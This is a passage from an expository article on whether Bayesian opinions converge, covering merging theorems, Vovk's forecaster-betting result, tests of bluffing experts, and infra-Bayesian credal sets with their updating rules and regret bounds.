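In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply that the standard is self-defeating because it demands extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. A fair coin's share of heads tends to one half with probability 1, but the set of sequences on which it does so is meagre. Someone certain that every sequence of tosses would be topologically typical would have to expect the frequency of heads to fluctuate wildly for every coin.

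This is a strong reply to the claim that people must believe in typical outcomes, but a weaker one to the claim that they should be allowed to take such outcomes seriously. Nielsen and Stewart explore this more modest standard in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019). It requires only that a prior give failure some positive probability wherever failure is typical, but no countably additive prior can meet it.

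The problem also does not affect every hypothesis. For the hypothesis that at least one toss lands heads, the Laplace learner fails only on the sequence of all tails, and a single sequence is a meagre set. *Pride and Probability* identifies classes of problems in which convergence is typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not.

### Humility through finite additivity

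Doob's theorem assumes countable additivity. Bayesians who do not consider this a requirement of rationality can give positive probability to their own failure to converge to the truth, so Belot's charge does not apply to them, as Adam Elga points out in *Bayesian Humility* (2016).

One such learner observes a coin that changes its bias once, at some toss N. The learner thinks the bias is equally likely to go from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.9. It is certain that N is finite but gives each particular value of N probability zero, which countable additivity forbids. At every stage, the learner is therefore certain that the change is still to come. If the tosses settle at nine heads in ten, it concludes that the bias started at 0.9 and will fall to 0.1. In fact, the bias has already risen from 0.1 to 0.9, so the long-run share of heads is 0.9. The learner could have predicted before the first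 toss that it would become certain of something false.

In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues report that deception also has probability 1 in Elga's own example. They deny that this counts as modesty. A learner that is certain of a falsehood acts exactly as it would if certain of a truth, so its earlier admission that it might be deceived never affects a decision.

They raise the same objection to one of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions, which mixes an ordinary prior with a finitely additive one that gives probability 1 to everything typical. For any finite number of tosses, the finitely additive part puts all its probability on the beginning of a single sequence. Once the tosses depart from that sequence, its weight falls to zero, and the learner becomes certain that the frequencies will not fluctuate wildly, even if they do.

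Elga maintains that giving up countable additivity does not make Bayesianism more open to the charge of subjectivity. But it does weaken the argument from merging, because the Blackwell-Dubins theorem can fail without that assumption.

### Agreement about which sequences are random

Zaffora Blando looks for a more meaningful premise than absolute continuity. She considers people whose priors are computable and asks when they agree about which sequences are random. A sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a prior has the long-run regularities, such as limiting frequencies, that someone with that prior expects. If every sequence that is random for Ann is also random for Ben, then Ben is prepared for the regularities that Ann expects.

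This agreement implies P ≪ Q, and therefore merging. Suppose P ≪ Q fails because some event has probability zero for Ben but more than 0.1 for Ann. For each k, there is a finite list of beginnings of sequences whose total probability is below 1/2ᵏ for Ben but above 0.1 for Ann. Because both priors are computable, a program can find such lists by searching. A sequence that has a beginning on infinitely many of these lists fails a Martin-Löf test for Ben. Ann gives the set of these sequences a probability of at least 0.1, so some of them are random for her but not for Ben, which contradicts the agreement.

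Zaffora Blando shows that agreement about randomness also leads to merging under several other definitions of randomness. The exception is weak 1-randomness, which covers only regularities that finitely many tosses can confirm, such as "heads comes up at least once", and so does not include the law of large numbers. Agreement about weak 1-randomness does not guarantee strong merging, and whether it guarantees weak merging is an open question.

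It is easier to ask whether two scientists expect the same long-run regularities than whether they give probability zero to the same events. But the conditions that ensure strong merging are all at least as strong as absolute continuity, and most are stronger, so they cover no pair of people that the Blackwell-Dubins theorem did not already cover. Requiring computable priors does not guarantee agreement either. The probability measures for a fair coin and a coin with bias 0.6 are both computable, but no sequence is Martin-Löf random for both.

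### Converge or lose money

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, drops the assumption of absolute continuity. Before each toss, two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire sequence of future tosses. A sceptic starts with one unit of money to bet against each forecaster and may buy bets at the prices that forecaster's probabilities imply. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy that ensures, on every sequence, that the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit.

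The strategy is to bet against both forecasters at once. Suppose they give an outcome probabilities p and q. The sceptic buys a bet from the first forecaster that multiplies the stake by √(q/p)/H, and one from the second that multiplies it by √(p/q)/H, where H is the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes. Each forecaster considers their own bet fair, since its expected multiplier is 1 under their probabilities. But the product of the two multipliers is always 1/H², which is greater than 1 whenever the forecasts differ. If substantial disagreements recur indefinitely, the product of the two capitals grows without limit, so the sceptic's capital must be unbounded against at least one of the forecasters.

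If one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6, H is about 0.995. After 1,000 tosses, the geometric mean of the sceptic's two capitals is about 160, so at least one has grown by a factor of about 160 or more, however the coin landed. For disagreements about tail events, the sceptic bets on many tosses at once.

This result does not require a true distribution, or that the forecasters agree about which events have probability zero. It holds on every sequence rather than with probability 1, and the forecasters need not use Bayes' rule. It assumes that they see the same tosses, and for simplicity Vovk's proof also assumes that they never give a finite sequence probability zero. Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that the theorem is only asymptotic, with no bound on how long convergence or discredit will take.

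Discrediting a forecaster can also be harsh. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin has bias 1/3 and the other uses Laplace's rule. Their opinions never converge in total variation, so the sceptic almost certainly discredits the Laplace forecaster eventually, even though its next-toss forecasts become nearly perfect. The sceptic would progress slowly, since the expected regret after 1,000 tosses is only 2.8 nats. Even someone who bet with knowledge of the bias would typically have multiplied their money only about sixteenfold by then.

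### Testing an expert who may be bluffing

A straightforward way to discredit an honest forecaster is to pick an event the forecaster considers very improbable and see whether it happens. Pomatto and colleagues ask what happens if the forecaster may be bluffing. Alice announces a test, and then Bob, who claims to be an expert, announces a distribution. The test should rarely reject a real expert who reports honestly, but should be able to expose someone who knows nothing and chooses an announcement at random in order to pass.

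Whether Alice can test Bob's claim to expertise depends on whether his opinion must satisfy a merging condition. If Bob may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, including merely finitely additive ones, an ignorant Bob can pass any such test with almost the same probability as a real expert, whatever the data. If he must announce an opinion that merges with every opinion absolutely continuous with respect to it, Alice has a test that an ignorant Bob cannot be sure of passing.

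She can use a very simple test, rejecting an opinion if the tosses begin with a run of heads that the opinion makes sufficiently improbable. At the 1 per cent level, she rejects a fair coin after seven heads in a row, and a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads after 44. If Bob chooses at random between announcing these two opinions, 44 heads in a row lead her to reject whichever one he announces. The test would fail if finitely additive opinions were allowed, because such an opinion can satisfy Savage's axioms and still assign probability 1, for every t, to the first t tosses all landing heads.

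This is a modest achievement, since an ignorant Bob who announces a fair coin passes unless the first seven tosses all land heads. For countably additive opinions, other researchers have built tests that expose an ignorant expert on all but a meagre set of sequences. But a meagre set can have probability 1, so such a test may be unlikely to catch him.

### What remains of the argument from convergence

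Coherence, shared evidence and Bayes' rule are not enough to ensure that people with different priors come to agree. The convergence argument still works for people who share a statistical model and disagree only about its parameters, provided that none of them rules out values the others allow and all of them are certain of what they have observed. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, finds that opinions can fail to merge if the shared evidence is uncertain and open to later revision.

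Agreement within such a group is not evidence that its model is right. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails forever, the sceptic and the optimist will increasingly agree that the next toss is equally likely to land heads or tails. Vovk's sceptic could not profit from their forecasts, because the strategy exploits only disagreement between forecasters. If a third forecaster expected the alternation, Vovk's sceptic could use that disagreement to discredit the other two.

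## Sets of distributions as hypotheses

So far, every hypothesis has been a single distribution, which gives a definite probability to every finite beginning. A learner that understands only part of its environment therefore has to invent probabilities for the rest. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision, avoids this by letting a hypothesis be a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution that fits what the learner claims to know, and the learner doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in it.

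### Credal sets and lower expectations

For a single toss, such a set can be an interval. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. In general, a credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. "Closed" means that any distribution the members come arbitrarily close to is also a member. The heads probabilities from 0 to 1/4 form a credal set. Adding those from 3/4 to 1 would break convexity, because an equal mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which is in neither range.

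Sets of this kind are much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) credits Levi (1980) with helping to establish them as representations of belief, and Walley (1991) with a standard theory of how to reason with them. Uncertainty that a person cannot express in probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Someone who knows only that an urn holds 100 red and black balls has Knightian uncertainty about the next draw, and the matching credal set contains every probability of red from 0 to 1. If they learn that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to 1/4.

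A credal set K gives a quantity f a range of expected values. The lower expectation is the smallest of them:

E_K[f] = min over P in K of E_P[f].

Suppose a learner bets one dollar at even odds on a coin toss, and the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Betting on heads has a lower expectation of −0.40 dollars, reached at 0.3. Betting on tails has a lower expectation of +0.10 dollars, reached at 0.45. Under the maximin rule, the learner chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, which is betting on tails. The learner may still lose the dollar, because the rule only protects against the worst probability in the set.

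Ordinary expectations are linear, but lower expectations are only concave, which means that the lower expectation of an average of two bets is at least the average of their lower expectations. For example, if the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an even-odds bet of 1 on heads has a lower expectation of −0.20, and so does the same bet on tails. Making both bets always yields exactly zero, which is better than the −0.40 obtained by adding their lower expectations. Maximin therefore rewards hedging. Kosoy finds it more elegant to define the theory's beliefs directly as concave rules for assigning expected values, with sets of distributions as an equivalent description.

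### Ordinary weights on the sets

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the Bayesian prior but applies it to sets. If the learner gives weights w₁, w₂, … to credal sets K₁, K₂, …, the value of a policy with return f is

w₁ · E_K₁[f] + w₂ · E_K₂[f] + …

The learner averages over hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. Equivalently, it can pick one distribution from each set, average them with the prior weights, and collect all the distributions that can result. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. Their Knightian mixture pools the sets without weights.

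Classical and Knightian mixtures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45 under one hypothesis and exactly 0.8 under another. With equal weights, the classical mixture gives heads a probability between 0.55 and 0.625, so a one-dollar bet on heads at even odds has a lower expectation of +$0.10. The Knightian mixture gives a range from 0.3 to 0.8, so the same bet has a lower expectation of −$0.40.

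A set with one member is equivalent to an ordinary hypothesis, so Bayesian learning is the special case in which every set has one member. At the other extreme, the set of all distributions always contains the true distribution but guarantees almost nothing. The designer must find sets that are narrow enough to be useful but still contain the true distribution.

### Even bits and odd bits

Kosoy's main example is an infinite sequence of bits. The learner suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 and has no idea what governs the odd-numbered ones. Let K be the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the event that all even-numbered bits are 0. K contains all mixtures and limits of its members, so it is a credal set.

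K contains the distribution whose odd bits are fair coin tosses. It also contains every distribution that fixes all the odd bits, even to a sequence that no program can print or to the sequence that always contradicts the learner's guess. By the earlier countability argument, no single prior could give weight to all of these distributions, but the learner doesn't need to find out which one is true.

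Suppose that before each bit the learner may either pass or bet on its value, winning 1 dollar if right and losing 2 if wrong. Betting on 0 at every even position earns a dollar each time under every member of K. Any deterministic bet at an odd position loses under some member of K, and even a secret random guess there loses 50 cents on average. The maximin policy is therefore to bet on the even bits and pass on the odd ones, which guarantees 50 dollars over the first 100 bits.

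Kosoy argues that a Bayesian's weighted average over K can't replace the set itself, because any average is again one distribution, with definite forecasts for the odd bits. A learner with limited computing power can only use averages of limited complexity, so it is effectively certain that the whole world has low complexity. A set allows part of the world to be simple and the rest to be beyond computation.

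The invented forecasts can do damage even where the learner was right. Suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses with equal weights:

- Even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair tosses.
- Odd bits are always 1, and each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6.

The actual sequence is 101010…, so each hypothesis contains one true pattern. On every pair of bits, the first hypothesis incurs 1 bit of log loss at the odd position, while the second incurs only 0.74 bits at the even position. The weight of the first hypothesis therefore tends to zero, and the forecast probability of a 0 at even positions falls towards 0.6. A bet on 0 has a positive expected return only when this probability is above two thirds, so the Bayesian bets on the first six even bits, wins every time, and then never bets on an even bit again. The first hypothesis is right about the even bits, but it loses its influence on those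 forecasts because it predicts the odd bits poorly.

The hypotheses can instead be two credal sets, one requiring only that even bits are 0 and the other only that odd bits are 1. The truth belongs to both. One plan is to bet on each pattern until it first fails. Under either set, one pattern never fails and betting on the other loses at most 2 dollars, so the plan's lower expectation over 100 bits is at least 48 dollars. No plan can guarantee more than 50 dollars. On the actual sequence, the plan wins all 100 bets.

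A Bayesian could fix this case by adding a hypothesis that joins the two patterns. But 20 separate patterns, each of which may or may not hold, have more than a million combinations, compared with 20 sets. The learning theorems in the next section address whether learners of this kind reliably find the right sets in general.

### The doubling blocks again

Laplace's rule gave poor predictions on the doubling blocks (one head, two tails, four heads and so on) because their share of heads swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever. An obvious response is to replace the single unknown bias with the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, which can be done in several ways that define very different sets of distributions.

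One set contains all coins with a fixed bias between 1/3 and 2/3, together with their mixtures. Past tosses are informative under every coin in this set, but the set does not contain the block sequence. A wider set lets the probability of heads change from toss to toss, as long as it stays between 1/3 and 2/3 given the tosses so far. This set also excludes the truth, because the blocks are deterministic and the true probability of heads is always 0 or 1. Every member of the set gives the first n tosses of the block sequence a probability of at most (2/3)ⁿ, which is below 2 per cent after ten tosses, so every member is singular to the truth. The same is true for any wider interval whose endpoints lie strictly between 0 and 1.

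A set of distributions defined by a constraint on long-run frequencies does contain the truth. The set consists of all distributions under which, with probability 1, the share of heads eventually stays within any given margin of the range from 1/3 to 2/3. It includes the block sequence, a fair coin and the alternating machine. The share of heads in the block sequence has no limit, so the constraint uses the range of values to which the share keeps returning.

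A technical obstacle is that closing the set of distributions that satisfy the frequency constraint would add every other distribution, so the constraint would rule nothing out. In infra-Bayesianism, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to all initial sequences of tosses up to some large length. If we follow any distribution for a million tosses and then switch to a fair coin, the result satisfies the constraint. By delaying the switch, we can get as close to the original distribution as we like.

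This can be fixed by specifying when the frequencies must be in range. For example, we can require a probability of at least 0.99 that the share of heads stays between 0.3 and 0.7 from toss 1,000 onwards. This does define a credal set, and it contains both the block sequence and the fair coin. Suppose a contract over 10,000 tosses pays the learner 3 dollars for each head and loses them 1 dollar for each tail. In the worst case, the share of heads is 0.3 with probability 0.99 and zero otherwise, so the lower expectation is 0.99 × 2,000 − 0.01 × 10,000, or 1,880 dollars. Because this is positive, the learner can accept the contract without any idea of how the next toss will land.

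The learner would refuse the same contract at even odds, although the Laplace learner would have come out 331 dollars ahead over the first ten blocks by betting a dollar each time on whichever outcome it considered more probable. That profit depended on the particular sequence and was not guaranteed.

A tighter constraint can even predict the turning points. In the block sequence, the number of heads h after n tosses always satisfies

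n/3 ≤ h ≤ (2n+1)/3.

A learner who assumes only this knows that toss 8 must land tails, because there are five heads after seven tosses and a sixth would exceed the upper bound of 17/3. The inequality determines tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in the same way. These are the first tosses of the blocks, where Laplace's rule goes wrong. But only someone who had already studied the sequence would choose those bounds, and they exclude a fair coin, because its first toss may land tails. Using sets makes it easier to include the truth, but the designer still has to work out which constraints hold.

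### Why updating each distribution separately fails

The learner also needs a way to revise its beliefs. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists several classical rules for updating credal sets, including Walley's generalised Bayes rule. When every member of the set gives the observation positive probability, this rule applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. Kosoy points out that such updating is dynamically inconsistent when combined with maximin. The policy that looked best before the observation may no longer look best afterwards, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

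An example with two coin tosses shows this. The first toss is fair. The second either always matches the first or always differs from it, and the learner has Knightian uncertainty about which. The learner holds a ticket that pays $1 if the second toss lands heads, and may swap it for 30 cents after seeing the first toss.

Beforehand, the best plan is to keep the ticket whatever happens. If the tosses match, the ticket pays when both land heads, and if they differ, it pays when tails comes first. This plan has an expected return of 50 cents. Always swapping yields 30 cents, and the expected return from swapping after only one of the two results could be as low as 15 cents.

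Suppose the first toss lands heads. After the learner updates each distribution separately, one gives probability 1 to heads on the second toss and the other gives probability 1 to tails. The ticket is now worth nothing in the worst case, so the learner swaps it for 30 cents. It would have swapped after tails for the same reason, so it always ends up with 30 cents, although it knew from the start that keeping the ticket was better.

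The plan worked because each branch offset the risk in the other. If keeping the ticket is a mistake after heads, it would have been right after tails. Separate updating discards the tails branch, so it no longer offsets the risk after heads.

### The scale and the offset

One solution is never to update at all, but to choose a complete policy at the start and follow it. To obtain an update rule that gives the same result, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution. The combined object is an affine measure, or a-measure. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, it is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. It gives a return f the value

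λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation over a set of such pairs is the smallest of these values. If every pair has λ = 1 and b = 0, this is the lower expectation of a credal set. The scale λ records how probable the learner's present branch was at the start, and the offset b records the return expected on branches that are no longer possible.

After an observation, the update has three steps:

1. Restrict each distribution to the branch that occurred, without rescaling it to total 1. The scale therefore falls in proportion to the probability of the observation.
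2. Add to the offset the expected return that the learner's plan would have earned on the excluded branches.
3. Shift and rescale the whole set so that a return of 0 everywhere has lower expectation 0 and a return of 1 everywhere has lower expectation 1.

In the ticket example, the plan was to keep the ticket. Once the first toss lands heads, both scales become 1/2. If the tosses match, the excluded tails branch would have paid nothing, so the offset is 0. If they differ, that branch would have paid a dollar with probability 1/2, so the offset is 0.50.

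| After the first toss lands heads | Tosses match | Tosses differ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, updating separately | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swap, updating separately | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Keep, with scale and offset | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap, with scale and offset | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.15 |

The last two rows match the values the learner calculated before the first toss, so the learner keeps the ticket. The third step then divides both worst cases by 0.5, which does not change their order.

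The scale matters when the distributions assigned different probabilities to the observation. Suppose one assigned it 0.5 and another 0.01, and the plan's expected return on the excluded branches is 0.6 under both. Updating each distribution separately would treat the two as equals afterwards. Keeping only the scale would be worse still, since multiplying returns by 0.01 makes the second distribution look like the worst case whatever the learner does. With the offset, the second distribution gives every option a value between 0.594 and 0.604 if returns lie between 0 and 1. The learner's choice therefore makes little difference under a distribution that made the observation very improbable, in this case at most 0.01.

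With only one distribution, the offset adds the same constant to every option and never affects a choice, so Bayes' rule can ignore it. Aryal and colleagues note that the new rule reduces to Bayes' rule in that case. The new rule also multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the difference between the lower expectations of two returns. One return equals 1 on the observed branch and the other equals 0, and both follow the plan elsewhere. For a single distribution, that difference is the probability of the observation. For a credal set, it measures how much returns on the observed branch can still change the lower expectation, so a hypothesis under which they can't change it gets zero weight.

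To maintain this consistency, the learner must calculate the offset using its goals and what it would have done on branches that never occurred, so its update depends on both. A Bayesian, by contrast, can update its beliefs before considering its goals.

### A bet against a predictor

A bet often used to motivate infra-Bayesianism involves two yes-or-no questions, A and B. The answer to each is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A predictor knows both answers, can foresee how the agent would bet on each question, and chooses which one to ask. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. It gains $1.10 if it bets correctly and loses $1 if it bets incorrectly.

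A Bayesian who considers both answers equally probable expects to gain 5 cents, so it bets. But the predictor asks a question that the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is

1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 dollars.

The Bayesian is not certain to lose money in any one round, but over 100 rounds the loss averages 47.50 dollars with a standard deviation of about 9, so an overall loss is almost certain.

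The Bayesian correctly assumes that its bet does not affect the true answers. Its error is to assume also that its way of betting does not affect which question it faces, and the two assumptions are easy to confuse. If a fixed joint distribution governs the answers and the choice of question, then at least one answer has a probability of 1/2 or more once the question is known, so some bet always looks favourable. Experience does not help within this class of hypotheses, because a Bayesian who notices that betting yes keeps losing will switch to no, and the predictor will foresee the switch.

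For the maximin agent, the credal set contains every joint distribution in which the answers are independent and fair, with no constraint on how the question depends on them. However the agent plans to bet on the two questions, it is wrong three quarters of the time under some distribution in the set, so the lower expectation is −0.475. Betting on only one of the questions is slightly worse, at −0.50, because the predictor can ask that question exactly when the agent would get it wrong. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so the agent refuses.

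That result depends on the predictor foreseeing everything the agent does. If the agent could bet according to a coin toss that the predictor could not foresee, it would be right half the time whichever question it faced. Its lower expectation would then be +0.05, and it would bet under maximin. Infra-Bayesianism usually treats policies as deterministic and any random-number generator as part of the environment, but this does not settle whether the predictor can read the generator.

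A Bayesian with a richer prior can learn to stop betting without supposing that its bets alter the answers. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that the predictor asks whichever question the agent would get wrong, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the question is chosen at random. A policy of betting is then worth 0.05(1 − w) − 0.475w, which is negative once w exceeds about 0.095. If w starts at 1/1000, the Bayesian typically needs about 36 rounds to reach that point and loses about 17 dollars on the way.

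The Bayesian needs to evaluate whole policies as well as have the richer prior. Suppose it waits for the question and then reasons that its decision can't change the answer, which is already fixed. If it expects to say yes, it concludes that no is probably correct, and the reverse if it expects to say no. Some bet looks favourable at every stage, so it keeps betting even though it knows about the predictor.

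Once the Bayesian evaluates policies, the two agents are hard to tell apart. Taking the worst case over a credal set is the same as calculating an expected value against an adversary who responds to the agent's policy in the worst way the set allows. A maximin agent that gave weight w to the credal set and the rest to a random question would stop betting at the same threshold of 0.095. So the example shows only that a prior over environments that ignore the agent's policy is inadequate for this bet, not that Bayesian probability is.

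The difference reappears if the predictor behaves less simply, for example by letting the agent win the first 20 rounds to tempt it into larger bets. The Bayesian's adversary hypothesis gave each win a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a random question, so the odds in its favour fall by a factor of about a million. The Bayesian would have needed a separate hypothesis about predictors that let the agent win at first. The credal set included such a predictor from the beginning, along with every other way of choosing the questions.

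### Predictors that are not adversaries

Worst-case reasoning can do badly in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is not trying to make the agent lose. An agent may take only an opaque box, or that box together with 1,000 dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the credal set allows every prediction, taking only the opaque box yields nothing in the worst case, while taking both yields at least 1,000 dollars. Maximin therefore recommends taking both. If the predictor foresaw this choice, the agent gets 1,000 dollars instead of the million it could have had by taking only the opaque box.

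Kosoy's remedy on AXRP is to add a claim to the hypothesis, that a false prediction leads to infinite utility. No observation can contradict this claim, since the predictor is never wrong. But it ensures that a false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both. A later version replaces the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

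The remedy works only if the prediction is tested. In a variant with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the 1,000 dollars behind after seeing that box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty, so the agent never faces a full box and can't show that the prediction is false. The false prediction therefore remains a possible worst case.

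## What set-valued priors guarantee, and at what cost

A learner whose hypotheses are credal sets can do without absolute continuity. One of its sets must contain the true distribution, and its hypotheses must be learnable, a condition defined below. Its long-run average earnings are then at least the value guaranteed by the set containing the true distribution, even if its prior gives that distribution no weight of its own. But the guaranteed value can be far below what someone who knew the true distribution would earn.

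### The exact statement

For an agent, a hypothesis H assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action. In each round, an imagined adversary picks a distribution from the set for the agent's action, and the pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. An environment is consistent with H if its probabilities could all be picks of this kind. Suppose each round's reward lies between 0 and 1. Every action has a lower expectation under H, and the highest of these is H's assured value, V. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a policy's regret against H over T rounds as

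T·V − (the policy's lowest expected total reward in any environment consistent with H).

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies, one for each number of rounds T, whose regret per round tends to zero against every hypothesis in the class as T grows. In any environment consistent with a hypothesis H in the class, the expected average reward of such a policy is at least V, the value H assures, minus an amount that tends to zero. If the environment is consistent with several hypotheses in the class, the bound holds with the highest of their assured values.

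The agent from the previous section, which maximises the weighted average of its hypotheses' lower expectations, also learns any countable class that is learnable. Maximising that average is the same as minimising the weighted average of the regrets, so the agent's weighted average regret is no higher than that of the policies in the definition, and theirs tends to zero per round. Since regret against a hypothesis is never negative,

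regret against hypothesis i ≤ (weighted average regret)/wᵢ.

The hypothesis therefore needs a positive prior weight wᵢ, as in the log-loss bound for mixtures, but the distributions inside its set do not.

A similar theorem holds for agents whose actions do not affect what they observe, and its proof relies on the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Suppose the prior gives positive weight to a credal set K that contains the truth P. By the minimax theorem, the agent's policy remains optimal if a suitable single distribution R replaces the rest of the prior. With P-probability 1, either the likelihood ratio R/P tends to zero or R's probabilities for future events merge with P's. In the first case, the rest of the prior stops mattering, and the agent acts to secure what K assures. In the second, a plan that does well under R also does well under the truth. In both cases, the agent's expected future return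 falls short of what K assures from then on by an amount that tends to zero, though the theorem gives no rate.

Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) gives a corresponding result for the forecasts themselves. If the true distribution belongs to one of countably many credal sets, a suitable method's forecasts converge to that set, though in a weaker sense than total variation.

### Why the assured value is the benchmark

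When an environment may be adversarial, the usual benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight. But if each decision involves several steps, regret against this benchmark can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in a family of problems that Appel and Kosoy cite.

A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each episode consists of 20 yes-or-no moves, and the agent wins only if it enters a fixed secret code. There are about a million possible codes, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. The best policy in hindsight wins every episode, and no learner can come close to it in the first 100,000 episodes.

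The same agent has no regret when measured against the assured value, which is the reward that someone who knew H, but not the adversary's picks, could guarantee. When every set has one member, this benchmark is the usual best expected reward. If the agent's hypothesis puts no constraint on the prizes, it guarantees no reward, so even an agent that never opens the lock has no regret by this measure. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes this weaker notion of regret as a trade-off for weaker assumptions.

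### A small number of actions

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. With finitely many arms, a simple policy meets the guarantee. It usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far, and it tries every arm infinitely often, though ever more rarely.

Suppose H assures V through a particular arm. Then, for any ε > 0, that arm's average reward eventually stays above V − ε, whatever the adversary does. Apart from the occasional trials, the agent plays another arm only while the other arm's average is at least as high. Each arm therefore yields about V − ε or more per play, and so does the whole sequence of plays.

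For example, suppose an agent knows that a red coin always lands heads with probability at least 0.6, but knows nothing about a blue coin. The agent earns a dollar for each head. The blue coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, which attracts the agent, and then lands tails forever. If red's average is 0.6, the agent returns to red once blue's average has fallen to that level, after about 667 tails. By then blue has yielded 1,000 dollars in 1,667 tosses, or about 60 cents a toss, so the agent has lost nothing relative to the assured value.

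This policy never used the hypothesis. As Kosoy notes, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle a limited number of arms and perform nearly as well as the best arm in hindsight. Sets become useful when there are too many actions to try one by one.

### Learning from averages

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown, as is the expected number of trips on the third road. The split between beach and cinema trips is unpredictable, and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

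The lights have infinitely many settings, and a tiny change to one light could send all the beach traffic to the cinema. Ordinary bandit theory does not apply, because no fixed distribution describes the traffic under a given setting. Methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms do not apply either, because they need the reward to depend on the action in a regular way.

But each hypothesis consists of only two numbers, the unknown constants. Since the constraints hold in expectation every day, the algorithm can learn both constants from the average traffic over many days, however the residents divide their trips. It never learns to predict that division, and looks for the settings that work best under the worst possible division.

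Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data and picks the one with the highest assured value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the list. The true hypothesis almost certainly stays on the list, so the chosen hypothesis's assured value is at least as high as the true one's. The agent either receives that much or obtains evidence against the chosen hypothesis.

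The regret bound for this algorithm assumes that each credal set contains all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The equations must depend linearly on the hypothesis, and the hypotheses must form a closed and bounded region of a D-dimensional space. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too steeply. Over N rounds, regret then grows at most like D²√N, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the sets but not on N. The rate √N is the best possible in general, because ordinary bandits are a special case and every algorithm has regret of at least √(kN)/10 on some ordinary bandit with k arms and rewards between −1 and 1. If the hypotheses are separated by a minimum gap, in a sense that Kosoy defines, regret grows only logarithmically.

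Requiring hypotheses to be defined by linear equations excludes some natural ones. For a single coin toss, a linear equation either fixes the probability of heads or leaves it unconstrained, so the previous section's range of 0.3 to 0.45 does not qualify. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses that consist of an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

### A prediction market over hypotheses

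Appel and Kosoy allow any closed convex sets and divide the problem into estimation and decision. For estimation with a finite list of hypotheses, they use an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who holds part of the total wealth. Before each round, the market sets one distribution for each action so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Each bettor bets on the distribution in its set closest to the market's. The bets use the square root of a probability ratio, much like those of Vovk's sceptic.

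If a hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the market's distribution is far from its set. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the market's total error must be limited. The error in each round is half the squared Hellinger distance, as defined earlier, from the market's distribution to the nearest member of the true set, averaged over the agent's possible actions. With n hypotheses, the total error is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is 12.2, however many rounds there are. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

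Predictions can be near the true set and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm always yields 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis, but the agent may keep playing that arm, expecting 0.9 and receiving 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate to a multiple of √T.

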